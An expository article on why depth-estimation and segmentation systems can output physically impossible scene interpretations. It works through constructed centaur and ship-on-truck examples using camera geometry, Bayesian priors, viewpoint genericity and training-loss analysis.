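# Depth and segmentation errors in scene understanding: why data-driven systems can give physically impossible interpretations of unusual images

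## Depth maps, segmentations and how they go wrong together

Scene understanding is the part of computer vision concerned with working out from images which objects a scene contains and how they are arranged in space. In many systems, one component estimates depth, which is the distance to each visible surface, and another performs segmentation, which divides the image into regions and assigns categories to them. Robots, driving systems and photo editors use one or both. Together, the depths, regions and categories form the system's interpretation of the image, which sometimes describes a scene that could not exist.

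In one constructed example, a person stands behind a horse whose head is out of sight, so that a human torso rises above the animal's shoulders, and the system's output describes a single creature, a centaur. In another, a truck drives along a harbour road with a large ship far out on the water behind it, and the output describes a truck carrying a ship. Nobody seems to have published exactly these outputs from a named model, but the smaller errors that would produce them are familiar. A person shown either photograph would usually reject the false reading at once. A data-driven system learns about scenes only by fitting examples and has no physical rules written in, and it is much less clear whether it can do the same.

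### What a depth model takes in and puts out

A depth map gives the distance from the camera to the visible surface at each pixel of an image. Stereo cameras and laser scanners (lidar) can measure depth, while monocular depth estimation predicts it from a single ordinary image. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes metric depth, which is in metres, from relative depth, which gives order or proportion without a unit. In a common form of relative depth, if a map D is valid, then so is αD + β for any positive scale α and any shift β.

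Training usually requires images paired with distances, and every source of such pairs has limitations. Lidar on cars measures long distances but covers few pixels, about 5% of each image in KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. Indoor depth cameras fail on windows and mirrors. Rendered scenes have perfect depth but are less realistic. Developers therefore mix sources and also use one model to label images for another. Depth Anything, a model from 2024, learned from 1.5 million labelled images and 62 million unlabelled ones for which other models had estimated the depth. A network can also learn without labels. It predicts depth for one view of a stereo pair (or one frame of a video), a program uses that depth to reconstruct the other view, and the mismatch in pixels serves as the training error.

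Two broad families of depth model are used in 2026. Discriminative models map an image straight to depth, typically with a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. Examples include Depth Anything, Apple's Depth Pro, UniDepth and the MoGe series. *MoGe-3* (2026) describes a model that predicts a 3D point for each pixel and one overall scale that converts the points to metres. A second network, working in 3D, corrects the depths over several rounds. Generative models are image generators retrained to turn noise into a depth map, guided by the photograph. Marigold made this approach well known.

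The distinction between the families is becoming less clear. Cañada and Garabito (2026), in *Iris-Z*, name MoGe-3 as the leading specialist and report beating it with a general image generator of 32 billion parameters, retrained to handle a picture and its depth together. Their model's average relative error over seven test sets is 3.56%, against 3.70% for MoGe-3. Each prediction takes 40 passes through the network, about 15 seconds for a small image on a data-centre chip. The error figures are the developers' own and leave out two high-resolution sets from MoGe-3's original nine, so the ranking at the top is close and depends somewhat on the protocol. *FoundationGeo* (2026) similarly reports that the best method for metric depth varies by dataset and that some methods get sharply worse on particular kinds of scene.

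In the common evaluation that Liu and colleagues ran, MoGe-2 had a relative error of 3.4% on indoor photographs and 38.4% on Sintel, a set of frames from an animated film, even after the evaluators had fitted the best scale and shift. No model in the comparison got below 28% on Sintel. Animated films differ from indoor photographs in many ways, so these results don't identify the cause of the gap, but they do show that a low error on one kind of image doesn't guarantee a low error on another.

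Averages like these can also hide large errors on small objects such as the ship. The usual measure takes the difference between predicted and true depth at each pixel, divides it by the true depth, and averages over the image. Suppose the ship covers 100 by 20 pixels of a one-megapixel photograph, and the model puts it at 100 m when it is really at 2,000 m. The error is 95% on those 2,000 pixels, but they make up only 0.2% of the image, so the average rises by 0.19 percentage points, not much more than the gap of 0.14 between Iris-Z and MoGe-3. A model could mistake a distant ship for a truck's cargo with almost no effect on its benchmark score. Liu and colleagues ask for tests of geometric plausibility to supplement pointwise accuracy, and this seems a good reason to have them.

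The same survey identifies where errors concentrate. Depth discontinuities, the sudden jumps in depth that usually mark the edge of an object hiding part of another, often come out over-smoothed, and distant regions are ambiguous. The harbour photograph combines both problems, since interpreting it correctly depends on detecting the jump in depth between a near truck and a far hull.

### What a segmentation model takes in and puts out

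Semantic segmentation gives each pixel a category label, such as "horse" or "person". Instance segmentation groups pixels into individual objects. *A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023) notes that semantic segmentation cannot separate two objects of the same class. For example, ten horses touching in a tight herd become a single region labelled "horse".

The centaur involves two different categories, but the labels alone still don't distinguish one creature from two. A centaur and a person standing behind a horse both produce a region marked "person" above a region marked "horse". A rider produces roughly the same map, although the rider's near leg would normally show against the horse's flank. Only the grouping of pixels into objects distinguishes one creature from two. The output describes a centaur if a single object contains both the person and horse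 pixels, and a person and a horse if they form separate objects, whatever their positions.

*Panoptic Segmentation* (Kirillov, He and colleagues, 2018) proposed a task that combines semantic and instance segmentation, in which every pixel receives a category and, for countable things, an object number. *Panoptic-DeepLab* (2019) uses a simple rule to form the objects. Its network predicts a centre point for each object and, for each pixel in an object, an offset pointing towards that object's centre. The program then assigns each foreground pixel to the predicted centre nearest to where its offset points, and gives each resulting object the category that most of its pixels carry.

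When the network misses the centre of a half-hidden person, this rule assigns the torso's pixels to the nearest remaining centre, which is the horse's. If the horse contributes 6,000 pixels and the torso 2,000, the majority vote labels all 8,000 as "horse". The final output then contains no person, only a horse with a very strange outline. A check for suspicious combinations of labels would miss the error, because the vote has overwritten the conflicting labels.

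Newer systems work from prompts. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's model of the same name, which takes an image and either a short noun phrase ("striped cat") or an example marked with a box, and returns a separate mask for every matching object. It also marks whether each pixel belongs to something the phrase describes. The model scores each candidate by multiplying the probability that the object is present anywhere in the image by the probability that the candidate matches, given that the object is present.

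*CoCo-SAM3* (2026) describes the same arrangement as one binary mask per concept, conditioned on the prompt. "Horse", "person" and "centaur" are therefore three separate queries, each with its own mask. The masks don't have to be mutually exclusive, so the same pixel can belong to all three. Whoever builds the larger system has to reconcile the masks.

People and models built the training data for SAM 3 in a loop. One model proposes phrases for an image and another draws masks. Human annotators, later joined by language models fine-tuned for the purpose, check whether each mask is good and whether any matching object lacks one. People then fix the failures by hand. The carefully checked part of the data holds 5.2 million images, 4 million different phrases and 52 million masks. It includes hard negatives, which are phrases for things that aren't in the image but that the model might wrongly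 find there. As described, the labels consist of phrases and outlines, without information about how far away a thing is, how large it is or what holds it up. Carion and colleagues recognise that occlusion obscures where an object ends. They had three experts annotate the test images so that more than one answer could count as right.

Image generators can also be trained to segment images. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) lightly trained Google's Nano Banana Pro to answer vision questions by drawing. For example, a prompt asks for a picture with every cat in red, and a program reads the regions from the colours. The resulting model, Vision Banana, scored 69.9 for semantic segmentation on street scenes, compared with 65.2 for SAM 3. This score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over categories. On SAM 3's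 own test of instance segmentation, Vision Banana scored 47.5 with help from a small language model, below SAM 3's 54.1, though SAM 3 was trained on data from the same source as the test.

Vision Banana also estimates metric depth, slightly more accurately than Depth Anything 3: 92.9% of pixels fall within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, against 91.8%. Using one network for both depth and segmentation doesn't guarantee that the outputs are consistent, because the model generates them in response to separate prompts and no step in the procedure compares them. Shared weights may well make agreement more likely.

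Grouping errors are easy to find on unusual images. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) shows examples from manga and other stylised pictures in which specialist segmenters split one object into several or merge several into one, while general image generators draw clean masks. Merging separate objects is the error in the centaur example. Because the paper's examples are curated, they show that these errors happen, but not how often.

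### One photograph, many scenes

The ship takes a little geometry. Hoiem and Savarese, in *Representations and Techniques for 3D Object Recognition and Scene Interpretation*, a textbook treatment, start from the pinhole camera, in which light passes through a single point onto a sensor. Similar triangles then give the size of an object in the image:

image size = focal length × object size / distance

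With the focal length in pixels and the object's size and distance in metres, the image size comes out in pixels. Doubling both the object's size and its distance leaves the image size unchanged. Because of this scale ambiguity, a photograph of a street is identical to a photograph of a perfect half-size model of the street taken from half as far away. An unknown focal length adds to the ambiguity, because a lens with twice the focal length gives the same object the same image size at twice the distance.

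An image leaves much more than scale undetermined. Hoiem and Savarese show a photograph of a man in a field alongside two other arrangements that project to exactly the same picture, one in which the whole image is a painting on the ground and one in which the objects float. Infinitely many arrangements would produce that picture, but very few of them are plausible. A depth model therefore cannot compute the answer from the image alone and has to select one using regularities in its training data.

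If the harbour photograph was taken with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a flatbed truck 10 m long, seen from the side at 100 m, spans 1,000 × 10 / 100 = 100 pixels. A ship 200 m long at 2,000 m also spans 1,000 × 200 / 2,000 = 100 pixels. If the two line up in the picture, the ship appears to fit on the truck like a load.

A visible strip of sea between the truck and the hull would show that the ship floats somewhere behind the truck, but the truck can easily hide that strip. Suppose the ground is flat, the water is level with the road, and the camera is 1.5 m up. A point on the ground then appears 1,000 × 1.5 / distance pixels below the horizon, with distance in metres. The truck's wheels, 100 m away, are 15 pixels below the horizon, and the ship's waterline, 2 km away, is only 0.75 pixels below it. The truck's deck is 1.6 m high, 10 cm higher than the camera, so its top edge appears one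 pixel above the horizon and covers the waterline. The line of sight from the camera to the waterline passes the truck at a height of about 1.43 m, so the deck and its frame need to be only 18 cm thick to block it. The line of sight that just clears the deck meets the ship 3.5 m above the water, so the hull below that height is hidden and the visible part begins exactly where the deck ends in the image.

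Hoiem and Savarese give a rule for calculating an object's height from a single picture. For a level camera, the object's height divided by the camera's height equals the object's extent in pixels divided by the number of pixels from its base up to the horizon. For the truck's deck, this correctly gives 16 / 15 × 1.5 m = 1.6 m. The rule needs the point where the object meets the ground, but the truck covers that point on the ship. The lowest visible piece of hull lies above the horizon, where flat ground below the camera cannot appear. Either something holds the hull up or something hides its base, and the truck is in the right place to do both.

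As Hoiem and Savarese note, occlusion almost always shows correctly which of two things is nearer, but not how much nearer. A system also has to recognise the occlusion first. Where a deck's edge meets a hull, a boat resting on the deck and a ship passing behind the deck can produce nearly the same boundary.

Suppose that the depth model misses the discontinuity there, perhaps simply because a grey hull sits directly above a grey truck. *Single Image Depth Estimation* (Mertan, Duff and Unal, 2021) describes an early model that pulled neighbouring patches of similar appearance towards similar depths, which is sensible nearly everywhere but wrong at this kind of edge. The ship's pixels then receive the truck's distance, 100 m. Solving the pinhole equation for the ship's length now gives 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10 m. Every other dimension shrinks by the same factor of 20. A shipping container 2.6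 m high becomes a box 13 cm high, but this error is hard to notice because the container, at its true distance of 2,000 m, spans little more than one pixel. The depth map now contains a boat-shaped object 10 m long resting on a truck, and trucks do carry boats of that size.

Relative depth avoids this mistake as long as the model finds the jump, since no positive scale factor can put a far object at the same depth as a near one. But it doesn't give the ship's size. Multiplying the true distances, 100 m and 2,000 m, by 0.1 and adding 90 m leaves the truck at 100 m but moves the ship to 290 m, where 100 pixels correspond to a length of 29 m. As affine-invariant relative depth, these distances are as valid as the true ones.

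Labels could supply the missing size. Mertan and colleagues consider familiar size the most important cue people use to judge depth in a single picture, and a system can use it too: distance = focal length × object size / image size. If an object is labelled "ship" and ships of this type are 200 m long, the distance comes out at 2,000 m. If the same image is labelled "boat", with a length of 10 m, the distance comes out at 100 m. But a wrong label produces a wrong depth, which then makes the label look right.

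### Three different failures

The failures in these examples are worth distinguishing because evidence for one is not evidence for the others, and fixing one may not fix the others.

In a depth error, only the distances are wrong. The system correctly separates the truck from the ship and outlines both well, but it places the ship 1,900 m too close. A laser scanner with enough range would expose the mistake.

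A wrong grouping is an error about which parts belong to the same object, such as treating the person and the horse as one. It can happen even when the estimated distances are right. A person standing right behind a horse is barely further away than the horse, so even a very accurate depth map might show only a slight step along the horse's back. More accurate depth estimates would therefore help less with the centaur than with the ship.

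A depth map and a segmentation can also each look plausible but together describe an impossible scene. For example, the segmentation may correctly separate a person from a horse, while the depth map places the person's torso directly above the horse's back, at the distance of its spine. The depth map would fit a rider, and the segmentation would fit a person standing behind the horse. Together they describe a person at a rider's distance with no leg on the near side, even though nothing is in front to hide one. The ship example is similar. A depth map with a 10 m load on a truck is plausible, and so is a label map with a truck and a container ship. The contradiction appears only when the distance and the label are combined with a fact found in neither output, that a ship of this kind is about 200 m long.

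If the photograph shows a real scene, a contradiction of this sort proves that at least one output is wrong, but not which one. The ship's depth might be wrong, or the label "ship" might be wrong because the object is a boat on the truck.

The design of the output can easily rule out some kinds of disagreement. *Uncertainty estimation in Deep Learning for Panoptic segmentation* (2023) points out that separately produced category and object labels may conflict, and that the panoptic task requires them to agree. This requirement doesn't cover distance, real size, or support relations (which object or surface holds another up), so a perfectly consistent panoptic segmentation can contain a ship on a truck. Liu and colleagues list joining depth with recognition and segmentation among the field's open problems. They note that the two could help each other, since depth could give objects their scale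 and recognition could give depth estimates a reference point.

### Impossible and improbable

An impossible scene breaks a physical or biological constraint, while an improbable one is only rare. The truck is a useful example because a single patch of 100 pixels covers the whole range.

| What the upper object is | Distance | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship on the water behind the truck | 2,000 m | 200 m | Ordinary |
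| A small boat on the truck | 100 m | 10 m | Ordinary |
| A 1:20 replica of a container ship on the truck | 100 m | 10 m | Improbable |
| A real container ship on the truck | 100 m | 200 m by its type, 10 m by the geometry | Impossible |

The last three rows share one depth map but differ in what the object is, and therefore in facts about size and weight that the map doesn't contain. "Truck carrying ship" is a poor description of the error because on some readings it isn't an error. The impossible claim is that a vessel 200 m long, weighing thousands of tonnes, rests on a vehicle 10 m long. Similarly, a living centaur is biologically impossible, but a bronze one in a park, or two people in a costume, is merely unusual. A system that never output a centaur would be wrong about the statue.

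Lists of what makes a scene well-formed tend to mix what is physically possible with what is common. Hoiem and Savarese repeat five conditions from the psychologist Irving Biederman: objects have support, nearer objects hide those behind them, and things appear in likely settings, in their usual positions and at their usual sizes. The second condition is close to a law for opaque objects. Likely settings are only a matter of frequency, since a sofa on a motorway is unusual but physically possible. Support falls somewhere between. Heavy objects need it, but balloons and birds can stay in the air without resting on anything, and a supporting object may be outside the picture. Usual size is also a matter of frequency, unless the type of object is specified so narrowly (a particular class of ship or a species) that a different size would contradict it.

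A check for impossibility therefore catches less than it might appear to. When the system places the ship at 100 m and labels it "container ship", a table of ship sizes is enough to expose the conflict. But if the label is "boat", the depth, grouping, label, size and support all fit an everyday scene on roads near the coast, even though that interpretation is wrong. To select the distant ship over the nearby boat, the system must use further evidence in the image or its prior, which is the probability it assigns to each scene before processing the image.

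## Why training frequencies may not rule out impossible scenes

Bayes' rule gives the standard way to combine a prior with the evidence in an image:

P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene)

The left side, the posterior, is the probability of a scene given the image. The likelihood, P(image | scene), is the probability that the scene would produce this image, and P(scene) is the prior. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The full rule also divides by P(image), which is the same for every scene being compared. In *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, Yuille and Kersten (2026) use these terms to describe vision as computer graphics in reverse. A graphics program turns a scene into an image, while a vision system must recover the scene from the image. When several scenes would produce the same image equally well, only the prior can make one more probable than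 another.

Even a system that always chooses the most probable scene will sometimes choose the wrong one. Mumford illustrates this in *Pattern Theory* with a 1970 experiment by Warren and Warren, who took recorded sentences and replaced the first sound of a word ending in "-eel" with noise. If the sentence went on to mention a shoe, listeners heard "heel". If it mentioned a table, they heard "meal", and if it mentioned an orange, "peel". They didn't notice that a sound was missing. But somebody could put a wheel on a shoe, and if the sentence had described that, these listeners would have heard the wrong word, because they heard the most probable one.

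### Odds for the harbour photograph

Some invented numbers show how the same thing can happen with the ship and the truck. Suppose that a truck and a distant ship appear together in 1 image in 100,000, and that in 1 in 100 of those images they line up so that the ship seems to sit on the truck's deck. Such alignments then occur in 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ of all images, or 1 in 10 million. Suppose also that a truck carrying a boat appears in 1 image in a million (10⁻⁶), and that the two kinds of image look much alike. The carrying interpretation is then 10 times as likely as the alignment, with a posterior probability of about 91%.

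The prior favours the correct answer, a distant ship, by 10 to 1, because trucks and ships appear in the same view ten times as often as trucks carry boats. The likelihood favours a boat on the truck by 100 to 1, because a boat on a truck nearly always looks like one, whereas a distant ship does so only when it happens to line up with the truck. Dividing 100 by 10 leaves odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the boat, the wrong answer.

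A system that always chose the boat would be right about ten out of every eleven such photographs, but wrong about this one. The frequencies in this example are already exact, so improving them wouldn't help, but evidence of the ship's true size would. Suppose several rows of tiny windows are visible on 50% of large ships at this distance but on only 0.5% of boats on trucks. Finding such windows multiplies the odds in favour of the ship by 100, making it 10 times as likely as the boat.

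This calculation assumes that the system has learned to connect rows of windows with size, and that the windows are independent of the other evidence. Yuille and Kersten distinguish statistically independent cues, which a system can combine by simple rules, from dependent ones. Haze, for example, makes a distant hull both paler and bluer. A system that treated paleness and blueness as independent would count the same haze twice and become too confident.

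### Accidental alignments

The factor of 100 for lining up is a crude form of the generic viewpoint assumption, which has a long history in vision research and holds that the observer is not in a special position relative to the scene. Freeman (1993), in *Exploiting the Generic Viewpoint Assumption*, gives the example of a drawing of a square. The drawing could show a wire cube, seen from the one direction in which the front edges exactly hide the back ones, but a slight movement of the head would reveal the other edges, so a square is the better guess.

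Earlier researchers mostly used the assumption as a yes-or-no test, rejecting any scene that required an accidental view. Freeman turns it into a quantity:

P(scene | image) = k × fidelity × prior × genericity

Fidelity measures how closely the image that the scene would produce matches the actual image, and k is a constant. The genericity term comes from adding up probability over everything that affects the image but that the system doesn't need to know precisely, such as the viewpoint or the direction of the light. A scene that would give nearly the same image from many viewpoints collects more probability than one that would do so from only a few. For a single such variable x, and a scene that matches the image exactly, the term is

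genericity = 1 / √( Σᵢ (∂fᵢ/∂x)² )

where fᵢ is the brightness that the scene would give pixel i. If the image changes quickly as x changes, the derivatives are large and the term is small.

In the harbour, moving the camera one metre sideways shifts the truck by 10 pixels and the ship by half a pixel. Because the camera can also turn to follow the truck, only the movement of one object relative to the other matters. This is 9.5 pixels for the distant ship and would be zero for a boat on the deck. If the alignment has to hold to within 5 pixels either way, the camera must be within a span about one metre wide. Raising the camera by a metre would lower the deck by 9.5 pixels relative to the ship. The first 2 pixels or so would uncover the bottom of the hull, and the rest would show a strip of water below it. If the truck is driving past at 50 km/h, it crosses the 10-pixel window in about 0.07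 seconds. A second frame of video would usually show that the ship is not on the truck, but in a single photograph, genericity counts heavily against the true scene.

The genericity term can outweigh a better fit. In a companion paper, *The Generic Viewpoint Assumption in a Framework for Visual Perception* (1993), Freeman compares two surfaces as explanations of one shaded image. A nearly flat surface, lit at a grazing angle, fits the image better than a more rounded one, with a relative fidelity of 0.98 against 0.61. But the nearly flat surface produces that image only when the surface and the lamp are in precise positions, so its genericity is 0.02, against 4.1 for the rounded one. Multiplying the two terms gives 0.02 for the nearly flat surface and 2.5 for the rounded one, which is about 125 times as high. The rounded surface was the correct explanation, because Freeman had made the image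 by adding noise to a picture of it.

In *Comparing Stories*, Jepson objects to using the generic viewpoint assumption without a prior. He discusses a drawing of blocks in which several edges line up. People see ordinary blocks from an unusual angle. The drawing could also show blocks floating in mid-air in exact alignment, with at least one cylinder distorted, and the edges of these blocks would line up from almost any viewpoint. The assumption alone therefore favours the floating blocks. People don't see them because freely floating blocks would very rarely be aligned this way, and this improbability outweighs that of the unusual viewpoint.

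Like the floating blocks, a 200 m ship resting on a truck would explain the alignment from any viewpoint, so only a low enough prior can exclude it. The centaur interpretation likewise explains why the horse's head is out of sight and why the person's torso rises exactly where a neck should be, which would otherwise be coincidences. With the invented numbers, the prior for the impossible ship must be well below 10⁻⁷ for the true scene to be clearly more probable. It is unclear whether a model could get a prior that low from its training images.

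### What zero cases can show

Nobody has photographed a real container ship on a truck, so the count in a collection of unedited photographs is zero. But zero cases in a sample don't show that the frequency is zero. If an event has frequency p, the probability of not finding it in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the frequency, which is about 3 / n. If 10 million images contain no cases, the upper bound is about 3 in 10 million.

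The bound is the same for an impossible scene and for a possible one that nobody happened to photograph. It is also higher than 10⁻⁷, the hypothetical frequency of the true scene in the harbour. At that frequency, a collection of 10 million images would contain one such alignment on average and have a 37% chance of containing none, so the counts for both the true scene and the impossible one could easily be zero. A model could then give the impossible ship a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the true scene 10⁻⁷, favouring the impossible one by 2 to 1, without contradicting the counts.

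More images lower the bound, though label quality also matters. For the 62 million unlabelled images behind Depth Anything, the bound would be about 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the harbour alignment would appear about six times. But if the models that supplied the depths for those images put the six ships at the distance of the trucks, the new model would learn the mistake from all six images. Large web collections pose a different problem because they include paintings and film stills of centaurs. A model trained on them has to learn that centaurs don't exist, even though their count in the training data is well above zero.

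The absence of a scene from the training images can be strong evidence against it if the scene would otherwise be expected to appear. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 images shows a loaded truck, that 1 in 1,000 large objects in the collection is a ship, and that the hypothesis being tested is that trucks carry large objects regardless of size. If the hypothesis were true, ten million images should contain about 10 ships on trucks. The chance of finding none would be about 1 in 22,000, so if there are none, the hypothesis is almost certainly wrong. But if only 1 in 100,000 large objects is an offshore drilling platform, the expected number of platforms on trucks is 0.1, and there is a 90% chance of finding none even if the hypothesis is true. A model that counts each kind of load separately would therefore learn that ships don't ride on trucks but almost nothing about drilling platforms, while one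 that groups loads by size could learn about both from the same images.

Neural networks don't keep such counts. They always generalise from their training examples, in a way that depends on the network's structure, the training objective and the form of the labels. These act as built-in assumptions, and where the counts are zero, they determine whether the impossible scene gets a probability of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻²⁰.

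A prior doesn't have to match frequencies. Feldman (2013), in *Tuning Your Priors to the World*, criticises the widespread view that the best prior copies how often events occur, and points out that Bayesian philosophy treats probabilities as degrees of belief. A person who knows some physics can give the ship on the truck a probability of practically zero without having examined any photographs of trucks. A purely data-driven system would have to learn that from its training data.

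### More combinations than images

Yuille and Liu (2018) argue in *Deep Nets* that, for many tasks, no dataset will ever be large enough to cover the unusual scenes. They consider a graphics program that draws one object and has 13 settings, such as camera position, lighting and texture. With 1,000 possible values for each setting, the program can produce 1,000¹³ = 10³⁹ different images, about 10³⁰ times as many as in the largest dataset they knew of. Real scenes contain many objects, which can partly hide one another, and the number of arrangements grows exponentially.

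Counting only kinds of scene gives smaller numbers but the same problem. With 1,000 types of object and 5 relations, such as "on" and "behind", there are 5 million ways to relate one object to another. Ten million images could in principle show each of them twice. Adding a third object, with its own relation to the second, gives 25 billion combinations, most of which will have no image. The images are also very unevenly spread. Yuille and Liu mention babies sitting in the road, which datasets for self-driving cars almost never contain, although a mistake about one would be terrible.

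Tsotsos and Luo (2021), in *Probing the Effect of Selection Bias on Generalization*, compare the size of ImageNet, a set of about 14 million labelled photographs used to train many vision models, with an estimate of how many images a person could tell apart. That estimate is at least 5³⁶ (about 1.5 × 10²⁵), which is 18 orders of magnitude larger than ImageNet.

A system may be able to interpret new images even if its training set covers only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Yuille and Liu estimate that people see 30 images a second, or about a billion a year. That is also a tiny fraction of the 10³⁹ possible images, yet people cope. Most of the missing images differ from existing ones only in ways that don't matter, such as a slightly different angle of the sun. A system that represents lighting separately from shape doesn't need an example of every shape in every light. Yuille and Liu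 call systems that build scenes from reusable parts compositional, and they leave open whether deep networks can learn to separate visual properties like this. They also don't expect the number of possible images to explode in fields where the surroundings hardly vary, such as medical imaging, where the pancreas is always next to the duodenum.

The kind of gap in the data probably matters more than the number of missing images. Tsotsos and Luo argue that if a training set leaves out some property of objects altogether, such as colour or tilt out of the image plane, a network may be unable to recover it. The ship's case is milder because training images show both ships and trucks at many distances, and only the combination is missing. That makes generalisation more plausible, though the model must still treat the two distances as separate when the objects touch in the image.

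Yuille has since become more optimistic about large datasets. In 2018 he and Liu thought it highly unlikely that deep networks, in their current forms, could cope with the explosion. Eight years later, Yuille and Kersten suggest that, for some tasks, models trained on a dataset above some critical size may work on almost all real-world images. They discuss Depth Anything and Segment Anything, a predecessor of SAM 3, as encouraging examples. They still conjecture that making failures understandable and guaranteeing performance will require structured models of the 3D world. Both views are compatible with the harbour example, because a model that succeeds on 99.99% of images could still fail on every image of a kind that makes up 1 in 10 million.

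### How training objectives can produce impossible outputs

Many networks don't choose between whole scenes. Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, which measures how far its output is from the correct answer, averaged over the training examples. When an image allows two answers, the output with the lowest average loss may not match any possible scene.

Suppose a pixel lies at the edge between the deck and the hull, and that the image gives equal support to a distance of 100 m and one of 2,000 m. If the loss is the squared error in metres, the expected loss for an answer d is

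½(d − 100)² + ½(d − 2,000)²

which is smallest at d = 1,050 m. Freeman states the general rule, that the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of the posterior. But the pixel shows either the truck or the ship, and there is nothing at 1,050 m except air or open water. If the doubt extends to the entire upper object, the output describes a vessel 105 m long and 1,050 m away, when the evidence supported only a 10 m boat or a 200 m ship.

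Developers can apply the loss to another function of depth, which changes the compromise. The table gives the best answer under four losses, for even odds and the 10 to 1 odds in favour of the boat.

| What the loss penalises | Best answer at even odds | Best answer at 10 to 1 for 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in depth | 1,050 m | 273 m |
| Squared error in the logarithm of depth | 447 m | 131 m |
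| Squared error in inverse depth (1 / distance) | 190 m | 109 m |
| Absolute error in depth | Anything from 100 m to 2,000 m | 100 m |

Minimising absolute error avoids the compromise whenever one distance is more probable than the other, because the best estimate is then the more probable distance. The usual benchmark measure divides the absolute error by the true distance, which favours the shorter distance. Estimating 100 m when the truth is 2,000 m gives an error of 95%, while estimating 2,000 m when the truth is 100 m gives an error of 1,900%. A model that minimised this measure should therefore estimate 100 m unless the ship were more than 20 times as probable as the boat. The rows of windows brought the odds to only 10 to 1 for the ship, so the estimate would still be 100 m.

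Yuille and Kersten discuss the choice of loss as part of Bayes decision theory, which selects the output with the lowest expected loss. If the loss is the same for every error, the best output is the most probable scene. They note that such a loss is a poor choice for continuous quantities such as depth, because it treats tiny and enormous errors alike. So there are good reasons to use losses that produce compromises. Generative depth models can sample one of the possible answers instead of averaging them.

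Using separate models for depth and for labels creates another problem, which remains even if each model always selects its most probable answer. Suppose the image leaves three scenes open, again with invented probabilities:

| Scene | Label of the upper object | Distance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boat on the truck | Boat | 100 m | 30% |
| A crate on the truck | Crate | 100 m | 30% |
| A ship behind the truck | Ship | 2,000 m | 40% |

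The most probable label is "ship", at 40%, and the most probable distance is 100 m, at 60%. Each model's output is the most probable one for its own task, but together they describe a ship on the truck, which has a probability of zero. A system that compared whole scenes would have chosen the ship behind the truck.

Nothing in the usual training corrects this. The depth model's loss compares its depths with the true ones, and the segmentation model's loss compares its labels with the true ones. Training a single network on the sum of the two losses changes little, because no term depends on both outputs. The correct answers in the training data are consistent with each other, so a network that always predicted them with full confidence would be consistent too. Contradictions become possible when the image is ambiguous.

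Developers could add a penalty term for contradictions between the depth map and the label. The system might divide the length implied by the depth map by the typical length for the label, and penalise the size of the ratio's natural logarithm. If a 200 m ship comes out at 10 m, the ratio is 1 to 20 and the penalty is about 3, compared with 0 at the correct distance. But a real 1:20 replica on a truck would get the same penalty if it was labelled "ship", so the term would have to be weak enough for good evidence to overcome it.

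### Physical laws as regularities in the data

A good reply to the argument from missing cases is that gravity, friction and the strength of materials affect what appears in almost every photograph, so a model might learn their effects from ordinary scenes and apply them to unfamiliar ones.

Jepson, Richards and Knill, in *Modal Structure and Reliable Inference*, show how much a physical regularity can contribute. They ask when an observer who sees no movement in an image may conclude that the object is at rest, given that something moving straight towards or away from the observer can look still as well. They write Bayes' rule as odds:

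posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose an object counts as being at rest if its speed is below a small value ε. The likelihood ratio in favour of rest is proportional to 1/ε². For a gas molecule, which moves at random in three dimensions, the prior odds of being at rest are proportional to ε³, so the posterior odds are proportional to ε. If ε is 0.01 and we ignore the constants, the likelihood ratio is 10,000 and the prior odds are 1 in a million, so the posterior odds are 100 to 1 that a molecule that looks still is moving.

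A ball on a desk gives the opposite result, because friction and gravity often bring balls to a complete stop. If the ball is at rest half of the time, the prior odds are even, and the same image gives odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of rest. An observer only needs to know that balls are often at rest, not how often they move at each speed. A system could learn a fact that simple from a modest number of examples.

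The same kind of regularity can also support the wrong interpretation. Because of gravity, objects usually rest on something, so when the lower edge of a hull meets the top of a deck in an image, the boat is usually on that deck. A model that had learned about support but not about size would become more confident that the truck was carrying the ship. To avoid this error, it would have to learn that trucks carry only loads below a certain size, and then apply this to an object it has never processed as a load.

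How well that works depends on how the model extends what it has learned. A model might, for example, represent the length of each load in metres and fit a bell curve to the logarithms of the lengths. If the typical load is 5 m long and the usual spread is a factor of 1.5 in either direction, a load of 200 m or more lies 9.1 standard deviations out and has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ under the model. If the spread is a factor of 2, the probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. These estimates differ by a factor of about a trillion, and no available number of photographs could show directly which is closer to the truth. But the difference hardly matters here, because if 1 image in 1,000 shows a loaded truck, even the larger figure makes a truck with a 200 m load 2,000 times less probable than the true scene, which has a probability of 10⁻⁷.

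So a model that has learned to represent size can rule out the impossible ship even if it has never processed a similar image. The argument from frequencies therefore shows only that training may fail to rule out impossible scenes. But a given model may not represent size in this way. The labels for SAM 3, for instance, contain no distances, and a depth model may have no labels from which to learn what a ship is. Representing size also wouldn't help with the everyday error, the 10 m boat, because it breaks no regularity and is still more likely by 10 to 1.

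Tests of language models offer some evidence about whether a system can learn from examples to distinguish impossible events from rare ones. In *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) tested five models released between 2018 and 2023 on 1,215 pairs of sentences, each describing a plausible event and a slightly altered, implausible one. The models almost always gave the plausible sentence a higher probability when the other was impossible, as with a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher. They did so less consistently when the other event was possible but unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny. Few texts are likely to contain either sentence about the laptop, so the models were probably generalising from what teachers and laptops usually do.

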